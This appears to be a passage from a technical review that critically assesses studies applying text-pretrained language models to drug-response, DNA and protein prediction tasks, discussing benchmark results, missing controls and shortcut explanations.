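Language models may still help to find the right measurements. In *LLM-Guided Retrieval for Prediction of Molecular Perturbation Responses*, Xiong (2026) had a language model choose drugs similar to a new drug from those already tested in the same cells, then averaged their measured effects. This was more accurate than choosing drugs by chemical similarity, with the largest gains on unfamiliar cell lines. *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses a similar approach to predict the effects of switching off genes and finds that a language model adds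 some information beyond a database of relationships. But its method needs earlier experiments on the same cell line, so it can't make predictions for untested tissues, where Li and colleagues had hoped the literature would be enough.

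## Text models applied to DNA and protein sequences

In many of the drug and gene experiments, a model could score well by recognising a name, but a raw sequence has no name attached. The letters MASGRLQLL at the start of a protein mean nothing in English, and a tokeniser built for text cuts them into arbitrary pieces of one to three letters. Recall helps with a few famous sequences such as insulin, but protein engineers usually want to know what happens when one amino acid changes, and most of those variants are unpublished. To predict their effects, a text model has to rely on patterns among the letters and on reusing the weights it learned from text.

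In *Lost in Tokenization*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models depend on words. They asked models what a protein does, which pathway it belongs to and where in the cell it sits. The models received either the raw sequence or a written description that standard bioinformatics tools had produced from known segments of the protein and from related proteins. Another language model scored the answers.

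| Model | Function, from sequence | Function, from description | Location, from sequence | Location, from description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.4 | 79.2 | 77.6 | 94.6 |
| GPT-5 | 19.6 | 77.3 | 64.2 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11.0 | 75.8 | 74.7 | 93.7 |

The comparison is uneven because the tools had already done most of the interpretation of the sequence, but it does show that these models could use biology described in words and could hardly use the raw sequence. The location scores are better, but a cell has few compartments, so a model could do fairly well by naming a common one. Zhuang and colleagues also conclude that adding the raw sequence to the description makes answers worse. Adding it lowered the scores of all three specialised scientific models they tested and, by a fraction of a point, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 scored about a point higher with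 both.

### English weights as a starting point

A model that fails on a sequence in its prompt might still learn from sequences with further training. *Is BERT a Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Learner?* (Kao and Lee, 2021) is an early study and the fullest test of this against random initialisation. Kao and Lee assigned each amino acid or DNA letter to a randomly chosen English token, so a protein became a string of unrelated words. They then fine-tuned BERT and similar text models on three protein tasks and four DNA tasks, and trained a network of the same design from random weights.

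The table shows average test scores. Most are accuracies, but two of the protein tasks use the Spearman correlation multiplied by 100, which is 100 if a model ranks all the cases in the right order and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the right order.

| Network | Proteins | DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 49.5 | 77.7 |
| BERT (English) | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| BERT (Chinese) | 62.1 | 86.2 |
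| RoBERTa (English) | 66.3 | 86.1 |
| Specialised model | 69.3 | 87.0 |

Text-trained weights beat random ones here by much more than the 3.4 points the frozen GPT-2 gained on protein folds. The learning rate doesn't explain the gap, since Kao and Lee chose the rate that worked best for the random network on a text task and one of the protein tasks. The advantage also held on most tasks when they used only 1% of the training data, or roughly 100 to 540 sequences. With so little data, both networks fitted their training examples almost perfectly, so the text weights must have improved predictions on unseen sequences and not only the fit to the training data.

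The specialised DNA model matched or slightly beat BERT on the three tasks where text weights helped most, although it had no pretraining and under a million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. It is a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the sequence. A large transformer trained from scratch on about 13,000 sequences is a weak baseline, and text pretraining may mainly have made up for that weakness. The specialised protein model is a fairer comparison because it has the same design and size as BERT but learned from protein sequences. Pretraining on English text gave BERT about three-quarters of the benefit that this model got from pretraining on proteins.

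Two further experiments suggest that much of this benefit does not depend on what English words mean. When Kao and Lee replaced BERT's word vectors with random ones and kept its other weights, about half of the gain on proteins disappeared. Words had been matched to amino acids at random, so their meanings can't have been useful. Perhaps the later layers work better with vectors of the size and spread they were trained on. Kao and Lee also pretrained networks on strings of nested brackets, which raised the protein average from 48.5 to 57.0, about half of BERT's gain. Pretraining on Kannada, a language of southern India, raised it to 60.4. Kannada's advantage over brackets could come from its richer statistics or from something specific to language.

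A larger text model didn't help. BERT-large averaged 43.6 on proteins and 70.4 on DNA, with scores that varied enormously between runs.

### L2G: adapting RoBERTa to DNA

In *L2G*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that a text model can beat models pretrained on DNA. Their tasks are to recognise features that help control genes, including promoters (where the cell starts reading a gene), enhancers (which increase a gene's activity from a distance) and histone marks (chemical tags on the proteins that DNA wraps around).

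L2G uses RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT with 12 layers. It adds a convolutional network before RoBERTa and a simple output layer after it. Training has three stages.

1. An automatic search designs the convolutional network. It trains two standard designs for one pass over the data, keeps the better one, and then adjusts how long a stretch of DNA each filter covers and how widely the filter spaces the letters it reads.
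2. The convolutional network learns to turn DNA into vectors that resemble RoBERTa's vectors for English text, while also learning to predict the labels.
3. Ordinary fine-tuning updates the whole system, including RoBERTa, on the labelled DNA.

The second stage minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α · MMD(text, DNA) + β · L_task

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two collections of vectors are. Its square is

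MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are text vectors, y and y′ are DNA vectors, and k is a measure of similarity, such as the kernel of a Gaussian process. If vectors are as similar across the two collections as within them, the result is zero. The text vectors come from 3,150 samples in a dataset built for finding names in sentences.

L2G adds the task loss because the DNA vectors could match the text vectors overall while enhancers and other sequences were still mixed together. It builds on an earlier method, ORCA, which used only an alignment loss in this stage. *Cross-Modal Fine-Tuning* (2023), which introduced ORCA, reported that closer alignment went with better accuracy, and that when data was scarce, ORCA matched plain fine-tuning that used three times as much data. But when Cheng and colleagues reran ORCA on a DNA dataset, closer alignment didn't reliably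 improve the predictions, and longer alignment training often made them worse.

L2G had the best score on 10 of 18 tasks in one benchmark and came second on six more. Its competitors were all pretrained on DNA, and the largest had 2.5 billion parameters. On a second benchmark, L2G was best on five of eight tasks. It also predicted the strength of two types of fruit-fly enhancer, doing best on one (a correlation of 0.76 with the measured values) and coming just behind a specialised convolutional network on the other (0.66 against 0.68).

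### Do the text weights deserve the credit?

Pretraining on DNA adds almost nothing for some networks, so beating a DNA-pretrained model is not necessarily strong evidence that training on text helps. *DNA Language Models* (2026) trained three networks with and without DNA pretraining and scored them on histone marks by the Matthews correlation, which is 100 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. Without pretraining, DNABERT-2, a transformer, fell from 56.0 to 42.3, while ConvNova, a convolutional network, stayed at 55.0, nearly equal to the pretrained transformer. *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining* (2025) cites similar findings from other groups, including randomly initialised models that matched or beat pretrained ones on enhancers and histone marks.

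L2G's carefully designed convolutional front end could therefore account for much of its success. The best check is a comparison with DASHA, which applies a similar automatic search to a convolutional network and uses no pretraining. L2G did better than DASHA on 11 of the 18 tasks. If each task were a coin flip, L2G would win at least 11 about 24% of the time, so the count is weak evidence that RoBERTa adds anything, although L2G's average score was also higher.

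In *L2G*, Cheng and colleagues ran a control that replaced RoBERTa's text-trained weights with random ones, and the text-trained weights scored higher on all three tasks tested. But those tasks, one histone mark (H3), one enhancer task and one promoter task, are poor choices for measuring the value of pretraining. *HyenaDNA* (2023) compared a small DNA model with and without pretraining on DNA. Pretraining raised its score from 79.9 to 81.7 on H3, from 58.6 to 62.6 on enhancers and by at most a point on promoters. On another histone mark, H3K4me3, the score rose from 40.2 to 61.2. If pretraining on text can substitute for pretraining on DNA, the benefit should show on tasks like H3K4me3, which the *L2G* control did not include.

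A randomly initialized transformer may also perform worse than no transformer, as it did in several of the forecasting experiments. The ablation suggests that text weights are a better starting point than random weights inside L2G, but it doesn't establish that they are why L2G beats models trained on DNA.

### Gene expression with a frozen language model

A gene's activity depends partly on DNA hundreds of thousands of letters away. *Long-range gene expression prediction with token alignment of large language model* (Honig, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses a frozen Llama 3 8B to try to capture these distant effects. Its method, GTA, works on about a million letters around the start of each gene.

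A separate network called Sei, trained on thousands of kinds of laboratory measurement, first summarises each block of 4,096 DNA letters as 33 numbers, so Llama never receives the letters themselves. Each number has a name, such as "promoter" or "T-cell" (for enhancers active in T cells). A trained attention layer then expresses each of the 251 blocks as a mixture of 100 vectors built from Llama's word vectors. Half of these 100 vectors are built from the whole vocabulary and half from only the words in Sei's feature names. The blocks pass through Llama's first eight layers, and a trained output layer predicts the gene's activity from 25 selected positions.

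On 2,850 held-out genes, GTA's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.653 with measured activity in immune cells, compared with 0.581 for Enformer, a leading specialised network. Any overlap between training and test genes would have favoured Enformer and the other older models, so leakage probably doesn't explain the improvement. The cause is less clear, but most of the improvement doesn't come from reading more DNA. A version of GTA that covered only 200,000 letters, about as many as Enformer, still scored 0.626, and versions covering 400,000 to 800,000 did no better than that.

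The prompt could also explain the results, because it gives Llama the gene's official name, its aliases and a written summary from a public database. If the summary describes a protein that immune cells make, the model has a strong hint before it processes any DNA. This is again recall through names, in a task that looks like sequence prediction. Honig and colleagues don't report results for a version without the summary, one with random weights in place of Llama's, or one with Llama removed.

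The missing controls matter because GTA borrows its alignment step from Time-LLM, a forecasting method. In most of Tan and colleagues' comparisons, Time-LLM did at least as well with its language model removed. The one ablation in the GTA paper varies how many of Llama's 32 layers the data pass through. Two layers gave a score of 0.575, eight gave 0.653, 16 gave 0.542 and all 32 gave 0.591. This irregular pattern doesn't suggest that deeper language processing helps. The eight-layer score is identical to the headline result, so the researchers apparently chose eight layers using the test genes, which would somewhat inflate GTA's score.

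### From English paraphrases to DNA

All of these methods train on labelled biological data. In *Can linguists better understand DNA?*, Liang (2024) tested whether a skill learned entirely in English could transfer to DNA without such data. Liang fine-tuned models on PAWS-X, a dataset of sentence pairs, to judge whether the two sentences in each pair mean the same thing. The pairs are deliberately tricky. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man asking for a passport to return to England through Scotland, and the second describes him asking for one to return to Scotland through England. The fine-tuned models then had to judge whether two DNA sequences were similar.

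With full-length sequences, the results were close to chance. With sequences cut to 50 letters, GPT-2 scored 78%, an English BERT 84% and a BERT trained on over a hundred languages 89%.

Shared characters could explain much of this. In a version with sequences of about 150 letters, 30% of the similar pairs were identical and in 40% one sequence contained the other. If those groups don't overlap and half of all pairs are similar, checking only whether one sequence contains the other would get 85% right. GPT-2's best run got 92%. Liang then built a harder set without such pairs, on which GPT-2's best run scored 79% and the multilingual BERT's 94%. But the similar pairs in this set were more than 85% alike and the dissimilar ones less than 55% alike, so counting matching letters should still separate them. The paper doesn't include such a baseline.

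The transferred skill may therefore be comparing the two halves of an input, which language models often do with text and which requires no knowledge of DNA. The transfer was unreliable. Across fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed, GPT-2's accuracy on the harder set ranged from 52% to 79%, with a mean of 63.6%. On French sentences, it stayed between 70% and 76%. One possible reason is that sentence pairs in PAWS-X always share most of their words, so fine-tuning on them doesn't determine how a model should label two strings with little in common.

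Liang also pretrained two small GPT-2 models from scratch, one on English alone and one on English, DNA and proteins. The English-only model scored 72% on the harder DNA set, compared with 84% for the mixed model, but it did better on a set of 50-letter sequences, scoring 80% compared with 67%. Results varied so much between seeds that neither difference is strong evidence that one model is better.

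### Matching DNA to protein

Models pretrained on ordinary text and fine-tuned on English pairs scored between 49% and 53% when deciding whether a stretch of DNA encodes a given protein, about the same as guessing. Counting shared letters doesn't help with this task, because DNA and protein sequences use different alphabets. Cells translate DNA three letters at a time, using a fixed table called the genetic code.

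In a follow-up, Liang (2025) added biological sequences to the pretraining and reported up to 81% accuracy, describing this as a rediscovery of the genetic code. The study used two test sets with different false pairs. One includes proteins made by altering or shuffling the true one, and the other uses unrelated proteins of similar length. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning on English sentence pairs.

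| Pretraining data | Altered proteins: before | after | Unrelated proteins: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| DNA and protein | 0.63 | – | 0.58 | – |
| DNA, protein and English | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| DNA, protein and seven languages | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Pretraining on English alone gave almost no improvement, so most of the improvement came from the sequences in the pretraining data. Fine-tuning on English pairs helped the model trained on seven languages but made the one trained on English and sequences worse. Adding languages also added gigabytes of training data, so the better scores in the last row may come from longer training rather than from the languages themselves.

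The "before" columns show models that nobody has fine-tuned. Their output layers are random, so their answers are arbitrary. Liang tried 100 random seeds, swapped the two labels whenever accuracy fell below 50%, and kept the best result, which amounts to a crude form of training on the test answers. The best fine-tuned models also came from 100 seeds. Only 1% of the runs on one test and 9% on the other passed 70%, and someone without the answers couldn't have known which run to trust.

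A model can also score high on these tests without knowing the genetic code. Liang trained one model directly on labelled DNA–protein pairs like those in the test with altered proteins. It reached 94% on that test but only 54% on the one with unrelated proteins. A model trained on pairs like those in the second test scored 99% on it and 54% on the first. A model that had learned the code would have passed both tests, so these two must have used shortcuts specific to each test, and the 81% could come from a shortcut too.

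### What protein models do with the same labels

A laboratory with a few measured protein variants can start from a model trained on millions of natural proteins. In *Can Tabular In-Context Learners Generalize to Biomolecular Property Prediction?*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one such model, ESMC, to turn each variant into a fixed list of numbers, which they treated as a row in a table. The table below gives the average Spearman correlation over 217 experiments in ProteinGym, a public collection of data on how mutations affect proteins.

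| Method | 8 labels | 64 labels |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 on ESMC's numbers | 0.361 | 0.537 |
| TabICL on ESMC's numbers | 0.327 | 0.505 |
| Ridge regression on ESMC's numbers | 0.308 | 0.461 |
| Fine-tuned protein model | 0.162 | 0.438 |

With eight labels, fine-tuning the protein model did much worse than leaving it frozen and giving its output to a table model. The best combination used ESMC as the protein model and TabPFN as the table model, neither of which learned from text. TabPFN contributes general patterns learned from small tables, and ESMC contributes information about which protein sequences evolution has kept or discarded.

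These correlations probably overstate how well every method predicts, because the test variants often have mutations at the same positions as the labelled ones. With full training sets and a larger version of ESMC, TabPFN-3 scored 0.782 on random splits but 0.570 when the test mutations lay in a separate stretch of the protein. Guan and colleagues also used the measured values to pick labelled examples that covered the whole range, which a laboratory can't do before measuring the variants.

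Protein models can rank variants without labels, since a mutation that looks improbable to a model of natural proteins is often harmful. Teufel, Kollasch and colleagues (2025) found in *Few-shot Protein Fitness Prediction via In-context Learning and Test-time Training* that these probabilities alone gave a correlation of about 0.42 on held-out experiments. Ridge regression given the probabilities and four labels scored only 0.26, and it needed about 32 labels to do better than the probabilities alone. Their own model, PRIMO, which had also trained on measurements from other proteins, scored 0.51 with no labels. After brief extra training on 128 labelled variants, it scored 0.67, compared with 0.63 for ridge regression with the same number of labels.

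PRIMO's zero-label score depends on whether its training data includes related proteins. When Teufel and colleagues used an older split that allowed overlap, the correlation for one yeast protein rose from 0.30 to 0.74, because the training data included 2,633 measurements of the same protein. Memorisation can evidently inflate biological models' scores as much as language models' scores.

Neither study included a model pretrained on text, so we can't tell from them what text pretraining would add at 8 or 64 labels. The closest comparison is Kao and Lee's, in which the protein-trained network beat the English-trained ones on all three protein tasks with the same labels, and protein models have improved a great deal since. For bare sequences, text pretraining has no demonstrated advantage over protein pretraining or, for DNA, over a good convolutional network. It may still be a useful starting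 point for unusual kinds of sequence that have no pretrained model of their own.

Text could add more by supplying what people have written about a protein, such as its function or the conditions in which it works. To test this, one could give TabPFN both ESMC's numbers for each protein and a language model's numbers for a written description of it, using a dataset that covers many different proteins. Swapping the descriptions between proteins would show whether their content improves the predictions.
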